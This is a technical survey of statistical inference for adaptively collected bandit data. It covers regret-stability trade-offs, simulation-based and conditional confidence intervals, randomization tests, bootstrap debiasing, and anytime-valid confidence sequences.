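MOSS is minimax optimal but unstable, while UCB1 is stable but falls slightly short of the optimal √T rate. Praharaj and Khamaru asked in 2025 whether any algorithm could be both stable and minimax optimal. *Bandit Allocational Instability* (Chen and Lu, 2026) proved that, under mild conditions, none can.

The argument needs only two arms and an algorithm that treats identical arms alike. Suppose that its regret never exceeds c√T.

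1. When the gap is zero, each arm gets T/2 pulls on average. An arm's count must therefore exceed 5T/12 with probability at least 1/7, or its average would be too low.
2. When the gap is 3c/√T, the regret is 3c/√T times the expected count of the worse arm. That count is therefore at most T/3 on average.
3. T rounds of data cannot reliably distinguish a gap of 3c/√T from a gap of zero. At the larger gap, the worse arm's count therefore still exceeds 5T/12 with a probability that does not vanish as T grows.
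4. The count thus averages at most T/3 but often exceeds 5T/12, so its standard deviation is of order T and it never settles.

Chen and Lu prove that, for normal rewards, the standard deviation of an arm's pull count under a minimax optimal algorithm is of order T at every gap from zero up to any fixed multiple of 1/√T. The algorithm is therefore unstable even for two identical arms.

Halder, Sengupta and colleagues adapt this argument to binary rewards and randomized algorithms such as EXP3. They state in the main text that no algorithm with regret of at most c√T can be stable in their sense, but they prove this in the appendix only for algorithms that treat identical arms alike, with two arms, binary rewards, and a gap that shrinks like 1/√T. One inequality in the proof, which bounds how much less likely the observed rewards become when the gap changes, does not hold in general. Restricting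 the inequality to runs in which the arm's rewards are not unusually low repairs the proof and changes only the constant.

The conflict concerns only worst-case regret, so a stable algorithm can still have logarithmic regret at every fixed gap, as UCB1 does. It also does not imply that Wald intervals fail under every minimax optimal algorithm, since some unstable designs have valid intervals. Chen and Lu say only that the normal limit probably fails, or at least that current techniques cannot prove it.

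Stability can also require only a very small increase in regret. For two arms, Yan and Zhong's regret bound for the wider draws is at most of order √(γT) for any gap between the arm means, and γ can grow arbitrarily slowly. The polylogarithmic factor therefore comes from the penalized EXP3 algorithm and is not required for stability.

### How much the counts must vary

Stability is a yes-or-no property of the limit. Chen and Lu also measure how far an algorithm is from having non-random counts. Let R be its worst-case regret and S the largest standard deviation of any pull count, also in the worst case. If R grows more slowly than T, then at long horizons

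R × S ≥ C T^(3/2),

where the constant C does not depend on the algorithm. They assume that identical arms have equal expected counts and that each arm gets at least one pull on average. The table leaves out constants.

| Worst-case regret | Least possible S | Example |
|---|---|---|
| √T | T | MOSS |
| √(T ln T) | T/√(ln T) | UCB1 |
| T^(3/4) | T^(3/4) | UCB with f(t) = t^(1/4) ln t, up to logarithms |
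| T | 0 | Pulling the arms in rotation |

At 100 million rounds, √(ln T) is only 4.3, so UCB1's counts must still vary considerably for some gaps. Chen and Lu conjecture that this variation causes the slow convergence to the normal limit described earlier. An experimenter can reduce the variation by enlarging the exploration bonus, and Chen and Lu prove that this achieves the best possible trade-off up to powers of ln T.

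*Toward the Optimal Regret–Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Ye and Zhong, 2026) proves the same inequality at every finite horizon, for any number of arms and without the symmetry assumption. The proof requires regret to be below a fixed fraction of T, because otherwise an algorithm could rotate through the arms for the whole experiment and have S = 0. The paper also constructs an algorithm whose product R × S is within a factor of ln K of the lower bound. The algorithm replaces each arm's UCB index with the lowest value that index has taken so far and adds λ ln(T/N_a), where λ is at least of order √(K/T), up to logarithmic factors. This index falls with every pull, so changing a single reward can change the final count only slightly.

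### Regret and precision

A valid interval may still be too wide to be useful. If the worse of two arms gets N pulls, the regret is ΔN and the squared standard error of its mean is σ²/N. Their product is σ²Δ for any N, so halving the standard error quadruples the regret. For the advertisement with a 10% click rate, a standard error of half a percentage point requires 3,600 showings and loses 72 clicks. At a fixed gap, a standard error of order 1/√T requires regret of order T.

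Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023) studied this conflict by looking for designs in which neither the regret nor the error of the estimated gap can be reduced without increasing the other. *Online Experimental Design With Estimation-Regret Trade-off Under Network Interference* (2024) extends their approach to experiments in which one person's treatment affects other people. *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (2025) gives a lower bound for such experiments, under which an estimation error of order 1/√T again forces regret of order T. *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (Xie, Cao and Xu, 2026) studies bandits that choose a set of arms in each round. Observing each chosen arm's reward, rather than only the total, substantially improves the attainable trade-off, mainly by making the estimated gaps more accurate.

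## Critical values from simulation, conditioning and rerandomization

An experimenter can choose a stable algorithm only before the experiment starts. If the data already come from an unstable one, the analyst can keep the sample mean and replace ±1.96 with critical values that fit the algorithm used. Han's simulated quantiles provide such values for Thompson sampling, but the analyst has to know which arms are tied. Other methods compute the critical values from the observed data.

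### Simulating the experiment for each candidate mean

Most of these methods build an interval by inverting a test. The analyst tests many candidate values θ for the arm mean μ_1, each at the 5% level, and the interval consists of the values that the test does not reject. It misses the true mean only when the test rejects the true mean, which a valid test does in at most 5% of experiments.

Cho, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, test each candidate by rerunning the bandit algorithm on artificial rewards. For a 95% interval for μ_1, the steps are:

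1. Choose a grid of candidate values θ.
2. Estimate the reward variance of every arm, and choose a simulated mean for each arm other than arm 1.
3. For each θ, simulate B complete experiments with the same algorithm and horizon. Draw arm 1's rewards from a normal distribution with mean θ, and the other arms' rewards from normal distributions with the means chosen in step 2.
4. Record arm 1's sample mean in each simulated experiment.
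5. Keep θ if the real sample mean lies between the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the simulated ones.

The real rewards need not be normal, and if they are binary, the analyst can simulate binary rewards. The simulated experiments reproduce how the algorithm responds to its own data, so the quantiles reflect any skewness this causes.

### Choosing the other arms' means

Step 2 is the hard part because arm 1's pull count depends on how it compares with the other arms, so the simulated quantiles depend on means the analyst does not know. Using the other arms' sample means fails near a tie because the estimated gaps are too inaccurate, which is also why the bootstrap that reruns the algorithm fails there.

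In the earlier two-batch design, usually called explore-then-commit, only the leading arm continues. Suppose the arms are tied and arm 1 leads after the first batch. Arm 2 gets no more pulls, so its sample mean stays at the lower of the two first-batch averages, which is 0.56 standard errors too low on average. If the simulation uses that low mean for arm 2 and the correct mean for arm 1, arm 1 leads in 65% of the simulated experiments instead of 50%. The simulated sample means then vary too little. Cho and colleagues show that the simulated distribution stays wrong in the limit, even if the analyst had T extra independent rewards from arm 2. In their simulations with 5,000 rounds, using the sample means this way gave error rates up to 12 percentage points above the nominal level.

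A safe alternative is to try every combination of values for the other means and reject θ only if the test rejects it for all of them. With three arms, 100 possible values for each of the other two means, and B = 200, this takes two million simulated experiments for a single θ.

Cho and colleagues avoid this by simulating "with optimism". They raise each of the other arms' sample means by

ln ln N_a / √N_a.

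When another arm has a higher mean, arm 1 gets fewer pulls, so its simulated sample means vary more and the interval widens. Each candidate then needs only B simulated experiments. The analyst could also set the other means to their largest possible value, such as 1 for binary rewards, but this can waste much of the data. If a two-armed experiment explores for half its rounds, the better arm's simulated standard error can be √3 times too large.

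The printed formula does not adjust for the units of the rewards. After 5,000 pulls it adds 2.1 standard errors if σ = 1 and 4.3 if σ = 0.5. For step counts with a standard deviation of 1,000, it adds only 0.002 standard errors, which gives no protection. Multiplying the addition by the arm's estimated standard deviation would fix this.

Under the theorem, the error rate is at most the nominal level in the limit if the addition shrinks more slowly than √(ln ln N_a / N_a). The theorem covers three designs: explore-then-commit with two arms, an upper confidence bound rule, and randomized algorithms that explore at a constant rate and quickly settle on a unique best arm. Under the last two, every pull count is stable, so the Wald interval is already valid at long horizons. The theorem is therefore most useful for explore-then-commit. It does not cover Thompson sampling with tied arms, where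 the Wald interval fails.

### Coverage and width in the simulations

Cho and colleagues tested 90% intervals on three arms with binary rewards. The success rates were either all 0.5 or 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, and the horizons ran from 200 to 1,600 rounds. The algorithm followed an upper confidence bound rule, except that in round t it picked an arm uniformly at random with probability t^(−0.7). This randomization allowed a comparison with the weighted estimates of Hadad and colleagues. The simulated intervals had similar coverage to the weighted intervals and were the shortest on average in every setting. The largest reduction in length, up to 50%, was for the worst arm. Each setting had only 200 runs, so an estimated coverage near 90% has a standard error of about two percentage points.

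Much of this gain may arise because the comparison left out the Wald interval. Under this algorithm, an arm's sampling probability in any round is close to either 0 or 1, and square-root weights work badly when the probability swings this much. By the width formula for those weights, the Wald interval for the worst arm at 1,600 rounds would be about 46% shorter than the weighted one, without any simulation.

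They also reanalysed a 2018 survey experiment in which batched Thompson sampling chose among wordings of ballot measures for 1,000 participants. For the three least popular proposals, the intervals were up to about 50% shorter than the original researchers reported. For the most popular ones, they were at most 0.059 longer than the best alternative's. Testing 100 candidate values with 100 simulations each took 39 seconds on a laptop, and the time grows in proportion to both numbers.

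The appendix's version for a difference μ_1 − μ_2 seems to have a flaw. It sets arm 2's mean to its raised value, sets arm 1's mean to that value plus the candidate difference, and then uses only arm 1's sample mean. Even when the candidate is the true difference, arm 1's simulated mean is too high by the amount added to arm 2's. With σ = 1 and 5,000 planned pulls of each arm, a 95% interval built this way would miss the true difference about 55% of the time. Combining separate 97.5% intervals for the two arm means would give a valid interval for the difference whenever those intervals are valid, though it would be longer than necessary.

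### Simulating the value of a policy

Praharaj and colleagues also fit a simulator to bandit data, but their method, Bandit Simulation for Inference, estimates the value of a policy (its average reward over T rounds) rather than an arm mean. The policy may be adaptive and may differ from the one that collected the data.

The method estimates the parameters of each arm's reward distribution, runs the policy many times in the simulator and averages the rewards. It also calculates how much this average would change if each parameter changed slightly, and uses these slopes to turn the uncertainty in the parameters into an interval for the policy's value. If a bandit algorithm collected the data, the parameter estimates need weights like 1/√e_t, and the algorithm needs a minimum sampling probability. The version with a guarantee also uses a larger critical value, which makes a 95% interval 43%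 longer when there are three unknown parameters.

In simulations with three arms and a horizon of 500, coverage was reliable, while standard methods for evaluating policies often undercovered. The theorem keeps the horizon T fixed while the amount of data grows, so it does not strictly apply to the most natural use, evaluating an algorithm from the single run that produced the data.

### Conditioning on the design

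Chen and Andrews (2023), in *Optimal Conditional Inference in Adaptive Experiments*, study experiments run in large batches. They require more than ordinary coverage, because an interval must cover 95% of the time conditional on the sampling probabilities, the number of batches and the quantity the analyst chose to estimate. All three may depend on the data, as long as the experimenter settles them before the last batch, so the analyst can estimate the mean of whichever arm was leading at that point.

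Using only the last batch meets this requirement, because that batch is an ordinary randomized experiment once its sampling probabilities are fixed. Chen and Andrews prove that no method can improve on this if there are no restrictions on how the earlier data may influence the design.

Most algorithms respond only to differences between arms. If every reward were higher by the same amount, epsilon-greedy would make the same choices, and so would Thompson sampling with a flat prior. (With a prior centred on zero, this is only approximately true.) If all arms have the same reward variance, the total of all earlier rewards is independent of the differences among the earlier sample means, just as the sum of two independent normal variables with equal variances is independent of their difference. The analyst can therefore condition on those differences and still use the total. If the variances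 differ, the analyst must first divide each reward by its arm's variance.

In the earlier example with two batches of 100 rounds and σ = 1, the first batch had 50 pulls of each arm and a total reward of 35, whose expected value is 50μ_1 + 50μ_2. The second batch had 90 pulls of arm 1, with mean 0.40, and 10 pulls of arm 2, with mean 0.30. Substituting these means into the expected value gives exactly 35, so adding the first-batch total to the data used for estimation leaves the estimates at 0.40 and 0.30 and changes only their standard errors.

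| Data used | Standard error for arm 1 | Standard error for arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Last batch only | 0.105 | 0.316 |
| Last batch and earlier total | 0.101 | 0.184 |
| All rewards, as in the Wald interval | 0.085 | 0.129 |

The last row has the smallest standard errors, but the Wald interval does not have the conditional guarantee. Conditioning discards the information in the earlier differences between arms. Under Thompson sampling this loss is unavoidable, because the sampling probabilities reveal those differences. Epsilon-greedy probabilities reveal only which arm led after each batch, so an analyst who knows the rule can condition on that sequence of leaders alone. The result is a normal distribution restricted by linear inequalities, and a standard sampling algorithm can draw from it.

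Chen and Andrews simulated four batches of 200 rounds with three tied arms and rewards of −1 or 1. The table gives the average length of the 95% intervals over 10,000 experiments, with coverage in brackets. The "leading arm" is the one with the highest sample mean before the last batch.

| Method | Arm 3, Thompson sampling | Arm 3, epsilon-greedy | Leading arm, Thompson sampling | Leading arm, epsilon-greedy |
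|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last batch only | 0.690 (95.2%) | 0.690 (94.4%) | 0.353 (95.1%) | 0.310 (94.9%) |
| Last batch and earlier total | 0.582 (94.8%) | 0.561 (94.9%) | 0.316 (95.0%) | 0.279 (95.0%) |
| Conditioning on leaders alone | – | 0.395 (94.7%) | – | 0.246 (95.0%) |
| Standardizing each batch separately | 0.292 (95.1%) | 0.286 (94.7%) | 0.203 (92.9%) | 0.203 (93.0%) |

For an arm chosen in advance, Zhang and colleagues' method of standardizing each batch gives intervals about half as long as the conditional intervals, which use the last batch and the earlier total. Its coverage is correct on average, but under epsilon-greedy it is too low in experiments where the arm led most often or least often and too high in the others. If the analyst instead estimates the mean of the leading arm, the method undercovers even on average, while the conditional intervals still have 95% coverage.

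The guarantee for the second row holds uniformly over a large class of reward distributions, including those with near ties. The batches must be large, and every sampling probability in the last batch must be either zero or above a fixed floor. The analyst doesn't need to know the algorithm's formula, only that it depends on the data solely through differences. Chen and Andrews point out that this makes the method suitable when researchers used their judgment to redesign the main experiment in response to a pilot study. The pilot then counts as the first batch.

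### Rerandomization

Randomization tests reshuffle the data in ways that would not change its distribution if the null hypothesis were true. *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data* (Nair and Janson, 2023) extends them to data from any adaptive algorithm whose sampling rule is known.

The simplest hypothesis to test is that all arms have the same reward distribution. The rewards then do not depend on the algorithm's choices, so the analyst can keep the sequence of rewards, rerun the algorithm on it many times and count how often the difference between the arms is at least as large as the observed one. Pocock and Simon proposed a test of this kind in 1975. The test has no power for a deterministic rule such as UCB1, because every rerun on the same rewards produces the same choices.

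Nair and Janson therefore also reorder the rewards, which is valid if the reward distributions do not change over time. In the three-round example, the better of two arms gets the third pull. If the rewards are 5 for arm 1, 3 for arm 2 and 4 for arm 1, the sample means are 4.5 and 3, a difference of 1.5. If the arms have the same distribution, all six orders of the rewards are equally likely. Applying the rule to each order gives a difference of 1.5 twice, 0 twice and −1.5 twice, so the one-sided p-value is 2/6, compared with 1 without reordering.

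With more than two arms, the analyst may want to test whether only arms 1 and 2 are alike. The reshuffled data must then keep each reward from arm 3 attached to arm 3, and some of the resulting datasets are more probable than others. Each dataset gets a weight proportional to

(probability that the algorithm makes these choices, given these rewards) / (probability that the reshuffling produces this dataset).

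The p-value is the share of the total weight, including that of the real data, that belongs to datasets at least as extreme as the real one. The unknown reward distributions cancel out of the weights. The test's error rate is at most 5% at every horizon and every sampling probability, including zero, but very unequal weights reduce its power because a few datasets then dominate the p-value. Nair and Janson use the same method to test whether an arm's reward distribution changed during the experiment.

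To turn the test into an interval for μ_1 − μ_2, the analyst subtracts a candidate difference δ from every reward of arm 1 and tests whether the adjusted rewards of the two arms have the same distribution. Whenever the algorithm pulls arm 1 in a rerun, the analyst must add δ back to the reward, because the real algorithm saw unadjusted rewards. The interval consists of the values of δ that the test does not reject. The method requires the arms' reward distributions to differ only in location, which rules out binary rewards with different success rates.

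The procedure gives no interval for a single arm mean, since raising both means by the same amount leaves their difference unchanged. It would give an interval for one arm's mean if the other's were known, as it might be for a standard treatment. Nair and Janson's theorem also allows a direct test of μ_1 = θ if arm 1's rewards are symmetric about their mean. The analyst would reflect randomly chosen rewards of arm 1 around θ, leave the arm choices unchanged, and weight each resulting dataset by the probability of those choices. These weights could be very unequal in a long experiment.

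For binary rewards, trial statisticians have exact tests of whether two treatments have the same success rate. If the rates are equal, all orders of successes and failures are equally likely given the total number of successes. *A burn-in(g) question* (2025) uses this fact to extend Fisher's exact test to trials that adapt to their results. *A computational method for type I error rate control* (2025) also describes an unconditional version, which sets the critical values so that the type I error rate stays below the nominal level for every possible common success rate. Both test only for equality, so neither directly yields an interval for a success rate.

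*Selective Randomization Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (2024) combines rerandomization with conditioning for experiments in which the data also influence which hypothesis the analyst tests. Its tests require no outcome model, and its intervals assume that the treatment effect is the same for everyone.

### Bootstrap debiasing

*Debiasing Samples from Online Learning Using Bootstrap* (Chen, Gao and Xiong, 2021) uses simulation to correct the sample mean itself. The method draws artificial rewards for each arm from a normal distribution with the observed mean and variance, reruns the algorithm 1,000 times, and calculates how far the simulated sample means fall below the observed mean on average. It then adds this shortfall to the observed mean. The analyst must be able to rerun the algorithm but doesn't need its sampling probabilities, so the method also works for UCB1.

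In experiments with 100 rounds and two normal arms with means 1 and 1.5, the correction reduced the worse arm's bias from −0.34 to −0.14 under an upper confidence bound rule and from −0.32 to −0.06 under Thompson sampling. The correction reduced the bias in all 16 combinations of algorithm, arm and reward distribution in the two-armed tests.

The theory covers only explore-then-commit. If both arms have normal rewards with standard deviation σ and get m pulls each before the leader takes the remaining rounds, each sample mean has bias

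−[(T − 2m)/(T − m)] × σ/(2√(πm)) × exp(−mΔ²/(4σ²)).

The bias is largest at a tie, and the bootstrap correction is too small there. The bootstrap replaces the true gap of zero with the observed gap, which is never exactly zero, so it always underestimates the last factor. Averaged over the observed gap, the correction removes about 82% of the bias at long horizons, however large m is.

Chen and colleagues provide no interval, and centring the Wald interval on the corrected mean can greatly reduce its coverage. Suppose two tied arms get 100 pulls each and the leader then gets the other 9,800 rounds. The leader's sample mean is already accurate, but the correction moves it up by as much as 2.8 standard errors. The nominal 95% interval centred on the corrected mean would then cover the true mean only about 38% of the time.

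### Requirements and near ties

| Method | Target | Knowledge of the algorithm | Computing | Near ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with raised means (Cho and colleagues) | Arm mean | Must be able to rerun it | B experiments per candidate | No uniform guarantee |
| Last batch and earlier total (Chen and Andrews) | Arm means and differences, even if chosen from earlier batches | Only that it responds to differences alone | A formula | Uniform guarantee for large batches |
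| Randomization tests (Nair and Janson) | Difference, if the distributions have the same shape | Probability of every choice | Up to minutes per test for 100 rounds | Exact at every gap |
| Bootstrap debiasing (Chen and colleagues) | Point estimate only | Must be able to rerun it | 1,000 experiments | Part of the bias remains |

Rerunning an algorithm requires its exact code and settings, including any manual changes during the experiment. If staff paused an arm for a day because of a complaint, the simulated experiments would have to pause it under the same circumstances, which staff may not have recorded. Without that record, an analyst can still use the last batch, provided staff made their decisions before it began.

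## Confidence sequences that hold at every sample size

An analyst who has neither the algorithm's code nor its sampling probabilities can still report a valid interval for an arm mean. Suppose a method gives an interval C_n for every sample size n, computed from an arm's first n rewards, and

P(μ_a lies in C_n for every n ≥ 1) ≥ 0.95.

A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval at every sample size n, and with probability at least 95%, all of these intervals contain the true mean. The idea goes back at least to Darling and Robbins in 1967. The Wald interval has nominal 95% coverage only at each fixed n separately. As with repeated significance tests, the chance that at least one of many such intervals misses is much higher than 5%.

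### Why the sampling rule stops mattering

With the earlier model of a prewritten list of rewards for each arm, the proof takes three steps.

1. Whether every C_n contains μ_a depends on the list alone. Call the list good if they all do. The list is good with probability at least 95%.
2. If the list is good, C_n contains μ_a at n = N_a, whatever value N_a takes.
3. The reported interval therefore contains μ_a with probability at least 95%.

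If N_a is zero, the interval is the whole real line. The proof does not depend on how N_a was determined, so it covers Thompson sampling with tied arms, MOSS, an arm that staff paused after a complaint, and an experiment that ended early because the results looked good. It would even cover an algorithm that could read ahead in the list. Bibaut and Kallus point out that, for a single arm, adaptive allocation and adaptive stopping are the same problem, since both only make the number of available draws random.

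Conversely, if a rule for turning an arm's first n rewards into an interval covers the arm's mean 95% of the time under every algorithm, it must be a confidence sequence up to the horizon. This is why the intervals have to be wide. An algorithm could pull the arm until its interval excludes some number θ, then switch to another arm for good. If the arm's mean equals θ, the final interval misses whenever any interval up to the horizon would have missed.

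### A confidence sequence from a martingale

Suppose the rewards are σ-sub-Gaussian, which means that for every number λ,

E[exp(λ(X − μ))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2).

Normal rewards with standard deviation σ satisfy this with equality, and rewards between 0 and 1 satisfy it with σ = ½. Let S_n be the sum of the first n errors X_i − μ, and define

L_n(λ) = exp(λS_n − λ²σ²n/2), with L_0(λ) = 1.

Each new reward X multiplies L_n(λ) by exp(λ(X − μ) − λ²σ²/2). This factor is independent of the earlier rewards, and its expected value is at most 1 when rewards are sub-Gaussian. So L_n(λ) is a non-negative supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is at most its current one. For normal rewards, the factor's expected value is exactly 1, so L_n(λ) is a martingale.

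A single λ would give a poor interval, with a half-width that shrinks only to about λσ²/2. The remedy is to average L_n(λ) over a normal distribution for λ with mean 0 and variance 1/(rσ²), where r > 0 is a constant chosen before the data arrive. The average is again a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1:

M_n = σ√(r/2π) ∫ exp(λS_n − λ²σ²(n + r)/2) dλ.

Completing the square turns the exponent into

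S_n²/(2σ²(n + r)) − ½σ²(n + r)(λ − S_n/(σ²(n + r)))².

The integral of the part that contains λ is √(2π)/(σ√(n + r)), so

M_n = √(r/(n + r)) · exp(S_n²/(2σ²(n + r))).

M_n becomes large when the total error is large for the number of pulls. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often this happens at any time:

P(M_n ≥ 1/α for some n) ≤ α.

To prove it, let τ be the first time that M_n reaches 1/α, and freeze the process there. The frozen process is still a supermartingale, so its expected value at any time n is at most 1. The frozen process is at least 1/α whenever τ ≤ n, so P(τ ≤ n)/α ≤ 1. Letting n grow gives P(τ < ∞) ≤ α. For example, with α = 0.05, a player who starts a fair game with one dollar has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 dollars.

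With α = 0.05, M_n therefore stays below 20 at all n with probability at least 95%. Taking logarithms, M_n < 20 is the same as

S_n² < σ²(n + r) ln(400(n + r)/r).

Dividing by n² and taking the square root gives the confidence sequence

μ̂_n ± (σ/n) √((n + r) ln(400(n + r)/r)).

Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) develop the general theory in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, where this is the two-sided normal-mixture boundary. The theory also covers skewed and heavier-tailed rewards, observations that depend on the past, and random matrices.

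### Width compared with the Wald interval

Measured in standard errors σ/√n, the half-width is

√((1 + r/n) ln(400(1 + n/r))).

It is smallest, at 3.04, when n is 8.21 times r. Setting r = m/8.21 therefore makes the sequence tightest at a chosen sample size m. The table gives 95% half-widths for σ = 1.

| Interval | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.196 | 0.0196 |
| Confidence sequence, tightest at 100 (r = 12.2) | 0.304 | 0.0357 |
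| Confidence sequence, tightest at 1,000 (r = 122) | 0.382 | 0.0325 |
| Confidence sequence, tightest at 10,000 (r = 1,218) | 0.894 | 0.0304 |

At the sample size m for which the sequence is tuned, its interval is 55% wider than the Wald interval, so matching the Wald interval's precision takes 2.4 times as many pulls. Setting m too low widens the interval only a little, but setting it too high can widen it a lot. A bandit experimenter rarely knows how many pulls an arm will get, so a low m is the safer choice.

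No confidence sequence can stay within a fixed number of standard errors, because the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the standardized error eventually exceeds any fixed bound. The best possible growth is of order √(ln ln n), and the normal mixture grows slightly faster, like √(ln n). Howard and colleagues also give a simple formula with the best rate:

μ̂_n ± 1.7σ √((ln ln(2n) + 0.72 ln(10.4/α))/n).

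For σ = 1 and α = 0.05, its half-width is 0.399 at 100 pulls and 0.0421 at 10,000, both larger than for the first normal mixture in the table. Apart from the first ten pulls, it is narrower than that mixture only after about 6.5 million pulls. Howard and colleagues prefer mixtures in practice because few experiments run for more than a hundred times their earliest possible stopping time.

Since μ_a does not change, an analyst may also intersect the intervals at all sample sizes up to N_a. The intersection has the same guarantee and is never wider than the interval at N_a. If the arm's mean reward drifts over time, the intersection can become empty, but the interval at N_a still makes sense as an interval for the average of the means at the times of the pulls.

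### Rewards with an unknown spread

The formula requires a known σ. For binary rewards, σ = ½ always works, but it makes the interval wider than necessary when successes are rare. For example, UCB1 pulls the treatment with a 3% success rate about 49 times. If one of those pulls succeeds, the sequence with σ = ½ that is tightest at 100 pulls gives an interval from 0 to 24%.

A mixture designed for binary rewards does better. For s successes and f failures, the analyst averages the likelihood p^s(1 − p)^f over all p between 0 and 1, then divides by the likelihood at a candidate rate. If the candidate is the true rate, this ratio is again a non-negative martingale that starts at 1, so by Ville's inequality it ever reaches 20 with probability at most 5%. The 95% confidence interval therefore contains all rates at which the ratio is below 20. With one success in 49 pulls, it runs from almost 0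 to 17%. The Wald interval, which undercovers badly here, runs from 0 to 6%.

For rewards with a known range but unknown variance, Howard and colleagues provide an empirical-Bernstein sequence whose guarantee holds at every sample size. It estimates the variance from the data and adds a margin for the error in that estimate. The margin widens the interval most in small samples. For an advertisement with a 12% click rate, one closed-form version has a half-width of about 29 percentage points after 100 showings, compared with 6.4 for the Wald interval. After 10,000 showings, the half-widths are about 1.5 and 0.64 points.

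Many rewards, such as purchase amounts, have no useful known bound. In *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*, Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021) showed that for such rewards the analyst can replace σ in the normal-mixture formula with the sample standard deviation. The rewards need only slightly more than a finite variance. The proof approximates the whole sequence of running averages with that of normal variables, whereas the central limit theorem approximates the average at one sample size.

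Asymptotic confidence sequences give a weaker guarantee than exact ones. A sequence of intervals is an asymptotic confidence sequence if the ratio of its half-width to that of some exact confidence sequence, usually unknown, converges to 1 with probability one. This restricts the intervals only in the limit, so it guarantees no particular coverage at any finite sample size. After one pull, for example, the sample standard deviation is zero, so the interval is a single point.

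Analysts therefore usually start such a sequence at some minimum count m. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) states the guarantee as a limit. As m grows, the probability that all intervals from m onwards contain the mean tends to at least 95%. The intervals may themselves depend on m. For a 3% success rate, m = 100 is uncomfortably small. With probability 4.8%, the first 100 pulls have no successes, so the interval collapses to zero and misses the mean. This uses up almost all of the 5% error allowance at the first look.

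Simulations by Howard and colleagues show the same weakness. They put an estimated variance into the normal-mixture formula and ran 1,000 experiments of 100,000 observations each. The intervals stayed within their stated error rate when the success rate was 50%, but they missed the true mean too often when it was 1%. The empirical-Bernstein sequence stayed within its stated error rate in both cases and was only slightly wider in large samples.

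Waiting until an arm has m pulls before starting its confidence sequence shortens the intervals, but leaves arms with fewer pulls without one. Herbert Robbins's boundary, which Waudby-Smith and colleagues adapt to estimated variances, has a half-width of √(7.8 + ln(n/m)) standard errors after n pulls at the 95% level. With m = 100, this is 2.80 standard errors at 100 pulls and 3.52 at 10,000.

Knowing the horizon T shortens the intervals further, because no arm can be pulled more than T times. Mathis and Waudby-Smith construct intervals that hold for all sample sizes between m and a fixed multiple of m. In one version, the half-width is the same number of standard errors at every sample size in that range. For counts between 100 and 10,000, that number is about 3.1 by a standard approximation. This version is a continuous counterpart of Pocock's correction for repeated tests, and it is also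 valid only in the limit of large m.

### The price of adaptivity

For a linear contextual bandit with d inputs and unknown coefficients, the same mixture argument works with a d-dimensional normal distribution for λ. The integral then contributes d logarithms instead of one, which leads to a widely used 2011 bound by Abbasi-Yadkori and others. Apart from a small term for regularization, its half-width in standard errors is

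√(2 ln(1/α) + ln det(I + XᵀX/r)),

where X is the matrix of inputs and I is the identity matrix. The second term is of order d ln T. With ten coefficients, 10,000 rounds spread evenly over them and r = 1, the half-width is 8.7 standard errors, more than four times that of the Wald interval. This widening by a factor of order √(d log T) is the price of adaptivity.

For fixed inputs no such factor is necessary, so researchers asked whether a better proof could remove it. Lattimore showed in *A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates* that in general it cannot. The result concerns a continuous-time model with Brownian noise and d + 1 coefficients. With probability one half, all coefficients are zero. Otherwise the first coefficient is 1 and the others are drawn from a normal distribution. The last d inputs follow a fixed schedule, while the sampling rule sets the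 first input so that, given the current estimates, the predicted response is zero in both cases.

As a result, the data never reveal whether the first coefficient is 0 or 1. The best estimate is always ½, and it is always wrong by ½. Yet the usual formula gives a standard error that shrinks as the inputs accumulate. If the schedule gives the d inputs equal weight, the smallest possible mean squared error, in units of the squared standard error, is

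[1 + d ln(1 + n/d) − d + d²/(d + n)] / 4,

where n is the length of the experiment. For d = 10 and n = 10,000 this is 15, so a typical error is nearly four standard errors. No estimator can do better, even with full knowledge of the sampling rule and of the distribution of the coefficients.

Khamaru, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression*, proved a lower bound in discrete time for a fixed number of coefficients. This bound, too, holds even when the analyst knows exactly how the data were collected. Adaptive sampling can increase the error far more when the expected reward is an unknown smooth function instead of a linear one. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, constructed a class of such functions and an adaptive design for which, with probability at least 6/11, the standardized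 error of the usual estimate grows like a power of the sample size. The power depends on how smooth the functions are.

All these lower bounds are for the worst sampling rule, and a stable algorithm avoids the extra width. They also don't apply to a single arm mean in a K-armed bandit, because Lattimore's rule needs inputs that combine several coefficients, and each pull of an arm involves only that arm's mean. Estimating μ_a is therefore a one-dimensional problem, and Lattimore notes that iterated-logarithm bounds remain possible in one dimension. The interval for one arm mean widens by a factor of order √(ln ln T), however many other arms there are.

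The simplest method for a difference between two arm means is to compute a 97.5% confidence sequence for each arm and subtract the endpoints. With equal pull counts and ideal tuning, the resulting interval is 2.4 times as wide as the Wald interval for the difference. Multiplying the two arms' processes M_n and applying Ville's inequality to the product reduces the ratio to 1.7. The product is a supermartingale from round to round because the algorithm picks an arm before seeing its reward.

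### Any algorithm, or the one that ran

Exact confidence sequences remain valid under near ties because their guarantee holds at every gap and every horizon. They also remain valid when the analyst chooses the target from the data. If an analyst computes a 99.5% sequence for each of ten arms, all ten contain their means at all times with probability at least 95%, so the interval for whichever arm looks best is valid too. Using 99.5% sequences instead of 95% ones raises the smallest half-width from 3.04 to 3.78 standard errors.

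The main objection to confidence sequences is that most experimenters don't need protection against every algorithm. If the sample size was fixed in advance and the rewards are normal, a confidence sequence's interval of 3.04 standard errors on each side covers the mean 99.8% of the time. If the experimenter chose that sample size so that a Wald test at the 5% level would detect a given difference from a standard value with probability 80%, the confidence sequence detects it with probability 41%.

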